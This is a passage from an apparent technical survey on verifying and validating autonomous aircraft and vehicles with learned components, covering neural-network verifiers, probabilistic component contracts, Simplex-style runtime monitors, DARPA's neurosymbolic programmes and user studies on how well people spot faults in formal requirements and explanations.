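Verifiers have improved much since then. An annual competition for such tools includes 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, and by 2023 the best tools could answer all or nearly all of them within about two minutes each. ACAS Xu is now a basic test that a new verifier should pass, and it no longer shows the limits of the best ones. Network size remains the main obstacle, because the general problem is NP-hard and networks that process images can have millions of units. Farooq and Iqbal used trees because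 they considered direct verification of their communicating drones intractable.

The ACAS Xu properties also cover only one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues distinguish such stepwise checks from multi-step ones, which follow a policy's effects over time. A network could give acceptable advice at every moment and still alternate between left and right turns until the aircraft collided. Proving that this cannot happen requires a model of how both aircraft move, like the model of the ball in Pong, and the proof is only as reliable as that model.

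Finally, the ten properties cover only the encounters that somebody thought to describe. Specifying what a network must not advise is easy when another aircraft is straight ahead, but much harder when the aircraft is off to one side and several turns would be reasonable. All ten proofs would hold whether the network's advice in those harder encounters was excellent or dangerous.

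## When rules and learned components work together

In many autonomous systems, a neural network interprets camera images and rules determine what the system does in response. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) recommend such hybrid designs, arguing that traditional engineering can't handle the complexity of the surroundings and that systems learned end to end are too hard to explain and validate. Developers of a hybrid system can prove properties of its rules, but the rules act on the network's output even when it is wrong.

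### A proved rule and a wrong report

Suppose the unmanned aircraft gets C, the report that the landing site is clear, from a neural network that classifies camera images. The developers have deleted R5, so they can prove that the aircraft never lands unless C is "yes". If the network mistakes a site with people on it for a clear one, R2 fires and the aircraft lands among them. The property still holds, because it requires only that the site be reported clear.

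Some made-up rates give an idea of the scale. Say the battery runs low on 1 flight in 100, the site is unsafe on 30% of those flights, and the network reports 2% of unsafe sites as clear. Ignoring traffic, the share of flights that land on an unsafe site is

0.01 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.00006,

or about 6 flights in 100,000. A fleet making 1,000 flights a day would have one such landing roughly every 17 days. If the network got half of the unsafe sites wrong, there would be 25 times as many, and the proof would be exactly the same.

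The 2% also needs a careful definition. If it applies to each image, and the network classifies ten images of the site while the battery is low, a single wrong "clear" is enough for R2 to fire. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, which raises the total to 55 flights in 100,000. The developers might therefore require three "clear" reports in a row. Independent errors would then almost never cause a landing, since the chance of three in a row is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. But successive images of one site show the same shadows and the same half-hidden person, so an error in the first image will probably recur in the next two.

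Published guarantees often omit this dependence on perception. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, found that assumptions about perception are less common in safety guarantees than in performance or feasibility guarantees. Most of the stated assumptions were about the model of the system.

### Contracts for components that make mistakes

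To use a figure like 2% in an argument about the whole aircraft, engineers can write a contract for each component. A contract states an assumption about the component's inputs and surroundings and a guarantee about its outputs. According to *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), two components fit together if the first one's guarantees satisfy the second one's assumptions. The network's contract might assume daylight and a clean lens, and guarantee that the network reports no more than 2% of unsafe sites as clear. The rules' contract might assume that a "yes" for C is always correct, and guarantee that the aircraft lands only on safe sites. Because the network's contract can't guarantee that every "yes" is correct, the combined guarantee has to be a probability.

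*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines the probability that a contract holds as the chance that a run of the system satisfies "A implies G", where A is the contract's assumption and G is its guarantee. The implication is true whenever A is false, so a network whose contract assumes daylight satisfies it on every night flight, however many mistakes the network makes. The contract is useful only with separate evidence about how often its assumption holds in service.

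If the network estimates a quantity, its contract can limit the size of the error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes such perception contracts with the example of a car that estimates its position in a lane. The contract gives a range of possible estimates for each true position, and it must meet two conditions. The range must include the network's actual estimates, at least in some relevant part of the environment. The car must also stay in its lane whichever estimate in the range it receives. Developers can prove the second condition without analysing the network. However, a wider range makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder, and there may be no range that meets both. A yes/no report such as C has no small errors to limit, so its contract has to state how often the report is wrong.

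Error rates also vary with the conditions. Suppose the network misreports 1% of unsafe sites by day and 9% at dusk, and one test image in eight was taken at dusk. The average error rate is then 2%. But batteries tend to run low late in the day, so perhaps half of the low-battery landings happen at dusk. The error rate for low-battery landings is then 5%, and about 15 flights in 100,000 land on an unsafe site. To account for such variation, *CUBICS* (2026) gives a component a separate guarantee for each combination of conditions such as rain, wind and time of day, along with a measure of how uncertain that guarantee is. Its evaluation covered individual components, and combining the contracts of several components remains future work.

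### When independence matters

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) sets out several ways to combine the probabilities of three contracts. It is about language-model agents, but the mathematics is general. If each of three components keeps its guarantee with 99% probability and failures are independent, the probability that all three do is 0.99³, or 97.03%. Without assuming independence, it is still at least 97%, because the probability that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of the three failure rates, which is 3%. Independence therefore makes hardly any difference when every component has to work.

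Whether errors are independent matters a lot when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the developers add a thermal camera that misses 5% of unsafe sites, and the aircraft lands only if both cameras report the site clear. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at 0.1% of unsafe sites, and the rate of bad landings falls from 60 per million flights to 3. If the thermal camera misses every site that the first camera misses, the rate stays at 60. Fog that obscures both cameras' views could keep the rate closer to 60 than to 3.

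The developers can avoid the assumption by measuring how often the thermal camera fails at sites the first camera misreported, then multiplying that rate by the first camera's failure rate. This calculation is exact but needs a lot of data, because a test with 1,000 unsafe sites would contain only about 20 that the first camera misreported.

Methods that follow a system over time need similar assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) derives a limit on the probability of error over a sequence of changing conditions, in any order. It assumes that the probability of each perception error depends only on the current conditions and the system's state. A smear on the lens would cause errors in one image after another, which would break that assumption unless the model included the smear.

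### Checking a learned controller during flight

Rules can also supervise a learned component. Suppose a neural network chooses all the aircraft's actions, and a small verified program intercepts any order to land while C is "no" and sends the aircraft home instead. The aircraft then never lands on a site that isn't reported clear, whatever the network does. This avoids the fidelity problem of extracted rules, because the proof covers the program that controls whether the aircraft lands, not an approximation of the network.

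Engineers call this arrangement a Simplex architecture. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller, a simpler high-assurance controller to fall back on, and a decision module that switches between them. The supervised controller can also be a person. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system with no machine learning that takes over from the pilot of a fighter aircraft to avoid hitting the ground.

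The whole system is safe only if the fallback works from wherever the aircraft is when the fallback takes over. Flying home is a safe fallback only while the battery can still get the aircraft there. In the earlier example, the flight home took 400 seconds in still air. If the network continues the mission until 390 seconds of power remain, the aircraft will not reach home even if the program switches correctly.

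Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, define the states from which a fallback works. Let φ(θ, x) be the state that an aircraft starting in state x reaches after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre. Let h be its margin to the nearest limit, such as a minimum altitude, and let h_b be its margin inside a smaller region where the manoeuvre is known to keep it safe indefinitely. State x is recoverable if

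min { h_b(φ(T, x)), the smallest h(φ(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T } ≥ 0.

The aircraft must stay within every limit for T seconds and end somewhere it can remain safe. The decision module therefore has to switch to the fallback before the aircraft leaves the recoverable region, which is usually well before it reaches a limit. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module predicts the state one control step ahead and switches if that state lies outside the region. It switches back only after the fallback has stabilized the system, because control could otherwise pass back and forth repeatedly.

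Delays enlarge the margin. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 15 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted airspace, and its fallback is to brake to a hover at 3 metres per second squared. Braking takes 37.5 metres. If the monitor runs once a second and its command needs half a second to take effect, the aircraft may cover another 22.5 metres before braking starts, so the monitor has to switch at least 60 metres from the edge. With a tailwind that raises the ground speed to 20 metres per second, the distance is 97 metres. A monitor can calculate this margin in flight to avoid intervening too early, but a small onboard computer may not finish the calculation in time.

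Singletary and colleagues tested their method on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their system gradually blends the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands as the margin shrinks. Over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and position limits in all 14 tests but exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g. The software had kept its commands within those limits, but its simplified model of how the aircraft responds to a command didn't include the overshoot. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software.

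Finally, a monitor helps only if it doesn't fail together with the component it checks. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what the two might share, including sensors, power, processors, communication and memory. The program that blocks landings uses the same C as the network, so it will allow the landing when C is wrong.

### NASA's monitored drone

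*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes NASA's test of a rule-based monitor on a real aircraft, an eight-motor drone. Separate computers on the drone monitored a commercial autopilot whose software nobody had verified to a high standard. When the computers detected a hazard, they used a table of rules to command the autopilot into a different flight mode.

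| Hazard | Action | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation lost | Land immediately | 1 |
| Less than 200 seconds of flight time left | Land immediately | 1 |
| Pilot's radio link lost | Fly to an assigned landing point | 2 |
| Obstacle within 50 feet | Hover | 3 |
| Risk of losing control and hitting people | Land immediately, fly to the assigned point or continue, depending on the risk | 1, 2 or 4 |

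In the first 61 flights, the computers only recorded what they would have done. In the next 54, the autopilot carried out their commands. One of these 54 flights triggered four interventions, and each matched the table. Another had seven events, and the monitor responded to six of them. The other was a weak link to the ground station, and the autopilot's own failsafe responded to it before the monitor detected the obstacle the aircraft was approaching. The system produced outputs at least once a second, and the researchers found no significant delays.

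The team also used formal methods to develop a component that checked whether each order made sense in the current state. For example, it allowed a hover only if navigation was working. Every order given in flight was valid, so the component rejected none, although laboratory tests had exercised its logic.

The flights are good evidence that the monitor detected hazards and switched modes in time, but much weaker evidence about the fallback modes. These modes belonged to the same unverified autopilot, so if it had lost control of the drone, the monitor would have had nothing to switch to. Ancel and colleagues write that a full system would include an independent, highly assured controller. The pilot also took over soon after most interventions, so the flights didn't test whether the manoeuvres would have ended safely.

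They also did not test whether the table was right. The buildings and crowds were virtual, and the researchers concluded that this setup gave good verification results but not full validation. At one point, the drone was between two virtual buildings and above a dense virtual crowd. The monitor had two recommendations, to hover and to land immediately. It correctly chose landing, which had the higher priority, and the drone began to descend. There may be a good reason for this rule, since a controlled descent could hurt fewer people than a fall, but someone has to justify it, as with the doubtful landing under R5.

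### When the monitor is as hard to build as the network

The drone's monitors used fairly simple measurements, such as distance and remaining flight time. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, asks whether engineers can always find a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. If not, the architecture only moves the verification problem from the learned component to the monitor and fallback.

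Cofer describes a project at the aerospace company Collins in which a neural network steered a taxiing aircraft by estimating its distance from the centre line in camera images. Monitors estimated the same distance from satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and the system used whichever estimate had the smallest expected error. The system could slow the aircraft before ordering it to stop, which gave the network time to recover and avoided needless stops on the runway. To test the system, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Because the team made this network perform badly on purpose, the test shows that the monitors can catch gross errors, but not how often they would miss subtle ones.

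This solution works because several ordinary instruments can measure an aircraft's distance from a line. No comparable instrument detects whether a landing site is clear. A stored map can rule out roads and buildings, but not a person who has just walked onto the grass. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Cofer calls perception a strong point of neural networks but the hardest function to verify, because the networks are large and their requirements are hard to state. Testing the camera and its network therefore still has to provide most of the evidence that the report about the site is true.

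### Rules written by a language model

Machine learning can also produce the rules themselves. The prototype that Rehan and colleagues published in April 2026 starts from a driving goal in plain English. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then performs four steps:

1. It breaks the goal down into conditions that would bring it about.
2. It merges conditions that overlap.
3. It translates each condition into a logical rule, using a fixed grammar.
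4. It judges which conditions are necessary and which combinations are sufficient.

The model has to justify its answers using a list of traffic laws and physical principles. The researchers took the initial laws from an earlier formalization of German traffic rules, wrote some basic physical principles, and used ChatGPT to extend both lists. In the full design, a second stage checks the new rules' syntax, looks for contradictions with the existing rule base, and verifies that required safety properties still hold. The published experiment covers only the four writing steps, and the researchers leave the use of a solver to find conflicts for future work.

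The first goal was to merge into heavy traffic. The model proposed eight conditions and condensed them into four: the driver's control and awareness, a safe speed, enough distance from other vehicles, and traffic that allows the merge. It classified only the first two as individually necessary. But when it removed conditions one at a time, it rated the goal as impossible if any one of the four was missing. These results contradict each other. Rehan and colleagues interpret them as showing that some conditions matter only in combination, but each of the "necessary sets" contains only one condition.

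The second goal was to hold a constant speed on a motorway. The model identified two combinations of conditions as sufficient. One was control of the vehicle, a legal speed, enough grip and no sudden changes in traffic. That combination doesn't exclude obstacles, so a rule based on it could keep a car at a constant speed even when something is lying in the road.

The translations also changed the meaning. "Driver maintains control of the vehicle" became a rule that a vehicle won't collide if it has a safe distance in front and behind and isn't changing lanes. The rule leaves out control, and it wouldn't apply to a merge that involves changing lanes. Under another rule, distances are safe whenever traffic isn't dense, which is false if one car is tailgating another on an otherwise empty road.

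A check for contradictions between rules could miss these mistakes, so checking against a principle would be more useful. The prototype's list included the principle that a vehicle may collide if there are obstacles, and a solver that tested the second combination against this principle might have found the omission.

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Two scenarios without a comparison to expert-written rules can't show how often any model makes them. The approach still has an important advantage over a learned controller because it produces a rule base. Developers can check, test and prove properties of the rules with the same methods they use for rules written by people, and the language model doesn't have to run on board once the rules exist.

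### DARPA's aims for ANSR

Two programmes at the US agency DARPA aim to combine rules and learning more closely. The earlier one, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), funds hybrid algorithms that learn from data and reason with explicit knowledge. According to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, ANSR considers a system trustworthy if it withstands disturbances and deliberate attacks, an assurance framework supports it with several kinds of evidence, and its behaviour is predictable from a specification.

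ANSR's case for hybrids begins with the limits of retraining and runtime monitoring. Retraining a network may not remove a defect. A runtime monitor can keep the system safe, but if the network often fails in unfamiliar conditions, the fallback will keep interrupting the mission. For example, a delivery aircraft that returns home whenever its camera network is unsure may avoid hurting anyone but never complete a delivery. ANSR's hypothesis is that networks would fail less often if they could use background knowledge about the world. SRI, a research institute, received $5.4 million to develop a framework that combines logic programs with large pretrained models. Collins has a project that uses contracts across the parts of a hybrid system.

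### CLARA and the ten-item proof

The second programme, DARPA's CLARA, invited proposals in February 2026. Its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated logical proofs and vetted building blocks. This is narrower than the usual meaning of assurance, since a verifiable and clear proof can still start from a false report.

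*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), a presentation by the programme's manager, lists the programme's targets. Systems must be fully verifiable and make no more errors than the best existing ones. In the 15-month first phase, they must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning. The time they take to reach a conclusion may grow no faster than polynomially with the size of the input. In the second phase, the same limit applies to training.

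Explanations must be hierarchical, and opening any step may reveal no more than ten items. The explanation of the aircraft's landing would easily meet this limit, because it opens into a rule and three facts: no traffic, a low battery and a clear site. But the limit applies to each step, not the whole proof. A proof with three levels below its conclusion, and ten items under each step, could have 1,000 items at the bottom, each readable by itself, just as individual rules in a large rule base can be. Readers would also want to open "the site is clear", but if that fact came from an ordinary neural network, they would find nothing readable underneath. CLARA addresses this by building the learned component itself out of logic.

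The target measures the proof's shape, and DARPA doesn't expect the development teams to plan studies with human subjects. A system could therefore meet the ten-item limit without anyone showing that people understand its explanations.

### Built in or added on

DARPA contrasts CLARA with the usual industry approach, which it describes as tacking specialized reasoning components onto a language model or similar system. The programme description, *CLARA*, states that such systems typically have weak assurance. According to DARPA's FAQ, the learned model in these systems typically sends requests to an external reasoner. In the systems DARPA wants from CLARA, the learned model uses logical reasoning both during training and to reach its conclusions.

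The criticism is fair where the learned model can ignore the reasoner, send it the wrong query or misreport its result. It is less convincing against a monitor that every command has to pass through. The proof about blocked landings didn't require any knowledge of the network, so the developers could retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof. Building the reasoning into the network would give up that separation. However, an external monitor can only reject a bad action, while built-in reasoning might help the network choose a good one, which is ANSR's aim. Developers can use both, and a cautious developer would probably keep the monitor even if the network improved.

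Computation could be an obstacle to CLARA's targets. Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking, Fast and Not So Slowly*, point out that logic solvers, which run on ordinary processors, slow down systems whose neural networks run on much faster graphics chips. They built a solver for graphics chips and used it to route drones under aviation laws written as rules. Grosof proposes to reduce the amount of computation. A full table of probabilities for 600 yes/no statements needs 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2¹⁰ numbers, or about 61,000, are enough. The groups must really be independent, so statements based on two cameras in the same fog belong in one group.

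Probabilities also have to be accurate. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) uses rules that reason with probabilities, together with language and vision models, to plan drone missions. Such a rule could allow landing only if the site is at least 99% likely to be clear. The rule helps only if sites that the network rates at 99% are in fact clear 99 times in 100. When a potential bidder raised this problem, DARPA answered that systems should also report what is known about their probabilities, such as upper and lower limits.

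### What tests of hybrid systems have found

CLARA's first phase cannot have finished yet, so the evidence has to come from earlier systems. Grosof cites a 2015 pilot in which rules checked whether banks complied with a US financial regulation. The pilot system was about 1,000 times faster than the essentially manual process of the time and produced about a hundredth as many false alarms. These gains are impressive, but they are over manual work, in a field where the rules are already written down and the system does not have to interpret camera images.

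*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) reports a more relevant test, which compared Scallop with purely neural systems that used the same type of network for perception. In Scallop, a neural network identifies what is in an image or recording and a logic program calculates the answer, with both parts trained together. The tasks included adding handwritten digits, identifying leaves and recognizing speech. The test measured how well each system withstood damaged inputs and deliberate attacks, and how accurate its stated confidence was.

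The hybrids did better than the purely neural systems on some tasks but not all. Their advantage was clearest where the logic was known exactly, as in arithmetic, and where there were so many inputs that the purely neural system struggled to learn the calculation. Considering more of the possible derivations made little difference to most measures. The hybrids needed less training data only in reasoning tasks where some answers were much rarer than others.

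Some hybrids learned shortcuts, reaching correct answers through wrong intermediate steps. In one task, which was to count the images showing a 3 or a 4, a network could label every 4 as a 3 and still get every count right, because the logic treats the two digits alike. Richards and colleagues found that hybrids with shortcuts were as accurate as the others in normal use but more vulnerable to attack. The readable intermediate labels were an advantage over a purely neural system because they made the shortcuts possible to find, but only if someone compared the labels with the images.

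## Whether people find faults by reading rules and explanations

Validation often ends with a person looking for faults. An expert reads a trace, a pilot reads a formal requirement, or a developer compares a network's labels with the images. Tests of how well people do this have had mostly discouraging results. People can read a rule correctly and still miss its fault, though they seem to do better when judging a specific case.

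### Understanding, trust and fault detection

Studies of explanations measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Understanding means being able to predict what a system will do, trust means being willing to rely on it, and fault detection means noticing when it is wrong. An operator who reads R5 may understand that the aircraft lands when the link is lost, the battery is low and there is no traffic. The operator may also trust the rule because it sounds sensible, but fail to notice that the landing site could be occupied.

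Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured all three in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula's predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and nearly the same predictions, but only some saw the formula, which used either two or eight features of each apartment.

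In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output, so they understood it better. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature formula, but they did not follow it more closely. The formula priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

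A second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. These participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

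The researchers did find the formula's fault by reading it. They noticed that it overvalued extra bathrooms and designed the odd apartment to expose this. They were looking for a case that would make the formula fail, whereas the participants were trying to price apartments. So a reviewer may find more faults in a readable rule base when asked to break it than when asked whether it looks right.

### Judging a formal requirement

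Many researchers recommend temporal logic partly on the grounds that people can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable. None had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 adults, most of them members of the public and some from formal-methods research groups. The requirements were in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical measurements and time limits to the operators for "always" and "eventually". Each participant saw 30 pairs of a requirement and a starting map for a game of capture the flag. The blue team won if it brought the flag home without running into a red player, and the red players never moved. Participants had to choose one of three answers:

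- The requirement is valid, because every path that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no path can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some path satisfies it and loses.

The average score was 45%. Half of the requirements were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid requirements but usually wrong about the dangerous ones, which allowed a loss.

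Each participant judged some requirements written as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so the symbols were not the main problem. Length made no significant difference either, but all the requirements were short (17 to 49 symbols). This suggests that a limit on the size of an explanation, such as CLARA's ten items per step, may not be enough for people to find faults in it. Participants were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

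Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning path and then stopped. A reviewer could likewise approve R5 after picturing a landing on a clear site, without considering an occupied one.

Siu and different colleagues tried to prevent this in a follow-up experiment, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). They gave 55 people a simpler game with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. One group just answered. The other two groups first had to draw three winning paths to answer "valid", or one losing path to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software also checked that each path satisfied the requirement.

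| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths that software checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and guessing would have scored 50%. The people who drew paths took nearly twice as long for little or no benefit. When they wrongly approved a faulty requirement, the paths they had drawn usually satisfied it. They had understood the requirement well enough to follow it, but drawing three winning paths does not rule out a losing one. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

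### Faults that nobody has mentioned

Reviewing a learned component is even harder, because the fault may be something nobody has thought of. If most training photographs of clear landing sites came from one camera that printed the date in a corner, the network might learn to report a site as clear whenever it detects a date.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues deliberately created faults of this kind by training some image classifiers to rely on an added tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a hint about possible faults. The table gives the median ratings.

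| Explanation shown | Sound model, no hint | Faulty model, no hint | Sound model, hint | Faulty model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts, such as stripes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a hint, two of the explanations made people more cautious about the faulty model, but only as far as the middle of the scale. The influential training images made people equally cautious about the sound model, so they did not help people tell the two models apart. People clearly rejected the faulty model only when they had both a hint and the explanation based on named concepts. That method tests only the concepts someone gives it, so it would reveal the faulty model's reliance on dates only if a developer thought to test for them.

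*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure whether an explanation method can reveal an unknown fault of this kind, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some methods may be able to. Their explanations may well contain the information needed to find the fault, but a person still has to notice it.

Recent experiments with written explanations have had mixed results. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with help from an AI system. Explanations that drew on specific evidence did not make them more likely to follow wrong advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiment, reports that the explanations did not make them less likely to follow it either. Participants also said they used the explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48.1%) than right (55.5%).

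Two other experiments are no more encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed a prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. This greater reliance helps only if the prediction is right. In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), when the AI's prediction was wrong, participants gave the right answer 33.67% of the time both before and after reading its explanation.

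The best contrary evidence comes from *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026). People rated a chatbot's false claims about data as less accurate when each claim linked to the analysis behind it than when they saw program code or no explanation. The links probably helped because readers could easily compare each claim with the steps and results of the analysis. For the aircraft, the equivalent would be showing the photograph of the landing site next to the report that the site is clear.

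None of these experiments used explanations in the form of rules, and there seem to be no user studies from 2025 or 2026 on whether such explanations help people find faults. *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* (Bobek and Mozolewski, 2026) cites evidence that experts and users prefer explanations with explicit decision logic, but people may prefer an explanation even if it does not help them find faults.

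Bobek and Mozolewski also describe one way these rules can mislead. Most tools that explain a learned model with if-then rules fit each rule to cases similar to the one they are explaining, so two rules can each be accurate for their own cases but contradict each other where they overlap. For a learned version of the aircraft, one explanation might be "if the battery is low, return home", based on cases in which nobody had reported the site clear. Another might be "if the battery is low and the site is clear, land". A reviewer might blame the aircraft for the contradiction, when the first explanation was too general. Bobek and Mozolewski add conditions to such rules automatically, which reduced their measure of contradiction by about 11% on average. A sufficient reason avoids this problem because it must hold for every possible input.

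### Would trained reviewers do better?

These experiments may be weak evidence of how well certifiers find faults. Most participants were not specialists, and they spent minutes on an unfamiliar game or an apartment. A certifier has professional training, knows the type of system, may have months to examine it, and can use tools and consult colleagues. None of the experiments tested certifiers, so the error rates they measured should not be applied directly to certification.

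The available evidence suggests that training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 people most familiar with the subject were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity. In older research summarized by Siu and colleagues, computer scientists trained in Z, another formal language, sometimes fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification referred to real objects. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than type of training did.

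*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested people who had all studied or used temporal logic. Two of the team had the idea after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic and nobody in the audience pointed it out. The team gave three kinds of task to two classes of students and to 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods.

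| Task | Errors by 57 students (2021) | Errors by 29 researchers | Errors by 11 students (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example run satisfies a formula | about 12% | about 3% | about 14% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The figures in the first row come from the number of misconceptions the study counted, so they may slightly understate the errors.

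When people wrote formulas, the most common mistake was to leave out "always". For the aircraft, that would mean writing land → C instead of □(land → C). The shorter formula applies only to the first moment of the flight, so an aircraft could satisfy it and land on an occupied site an hour later. Many students also forgot that "p until q" requires q to happen eventually. Someone making this mistake would think the aircraft could satisfy the requirement that the battery is not empty until it is home or has landed without ever getting home or landing.

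The questions had confused earlier students, so experts probably make fewer mistakes with ordinary formulas. But a reader who made mistakes at a third of the researchers' rate would still misread about one of the 23 properties that Webster and colleagues listed for their aircraft.

Engineers in industry also report difficulty. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch. Of the 30 who rated how hard it is to check that detailed requirements agree with higher-level ones, 24 said it was hard to some degree. One safety engineer thought writing correct requirements was harder, and commented that without them "there is no benefit from making your (flawed) specification consistent". Another engineer expected that formal evidence might be difficult to present to an outside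 certification authority whose staff were not experts in formal verification.

The objection is right about the exact numbers, but it does not justify assuming that a trained reader will find the faults. People with training also show the tendency to approve. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data, they found signs that people had more trouble recognizing when a run broke a formula than when it satisfied one.

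### What seems to help

All three of Greenman and colleagues' groups made the fewest errors when they judged example runs, partly because these were yes/no questions, which people can guess. Still, the result suggests that reviewers should spend less time reading formulas and more time judging what the formulas allow. A tool can generate the runs, so reviewers don't have to think of the dangerous ones themselves. Hurley and colleagues suggest choosing varied runs that only just satisfy a requirement, since these are likely to include cases the requirement's author overlooked. For the requirement that the aircraft never lands unless the site is reported clear, one such run would show the aircraft circling until its battery was empty, which a pilot would reject immediately without reading any logic.

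*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) gives some informal support. Its authors, who have a background in logic, wrote formulas for dangerous driving situations with a tool that generates examples of what a formula allows. They report, from their own experience rather than a controlled test, that even they found the tool useful for refining their formulas.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) goes further by removing the need for the person to write or read formulas. The program starts with a large set of possible formulas, and the person labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable. Each label eliminates every formula inconsistent with it. The program then looks for a run on which the remaining formulas differ and asks the person to label it. If the two remaining candidates for the aircraft were "never land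 unless the site is reported clear" and "never land unless the site is reported clear or the battery is low", the program would show a landing with a low battery and no report that the site was clear. The person's label would eliminate one of them. The method assumes that the person labels the runs correctly, so it cannot correct someone who is mistaken about what the aircraft should do.

Counterexamples from a model checker are also specific cases, but the raw output can be a long list of variables and values. Kaleeswaran and colleagues developed a tool that highlights the states and variables involved in a fault and names the conflicting requirements in structured English. They tried it with 13 Bosch engineers who knew formal methods, and most said they understood the fault better and faster than from the raw output. The study had no comparison group. The model checker had also already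 found the fault, so the results are evidence about understanding more than detection. They are still useful, because an engineer who does not understand a counterexample may dismiss it or make the wrong repair.

Reviewers may also do better if they decide what should happen before they see what the system does. In the third of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula were then no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who could not. The researchers think estimating first may have led people to notice the unusual apartments. This is another reason to ask pilots for the right action in each of the aircraft's test cases before showing them the action the rules give.

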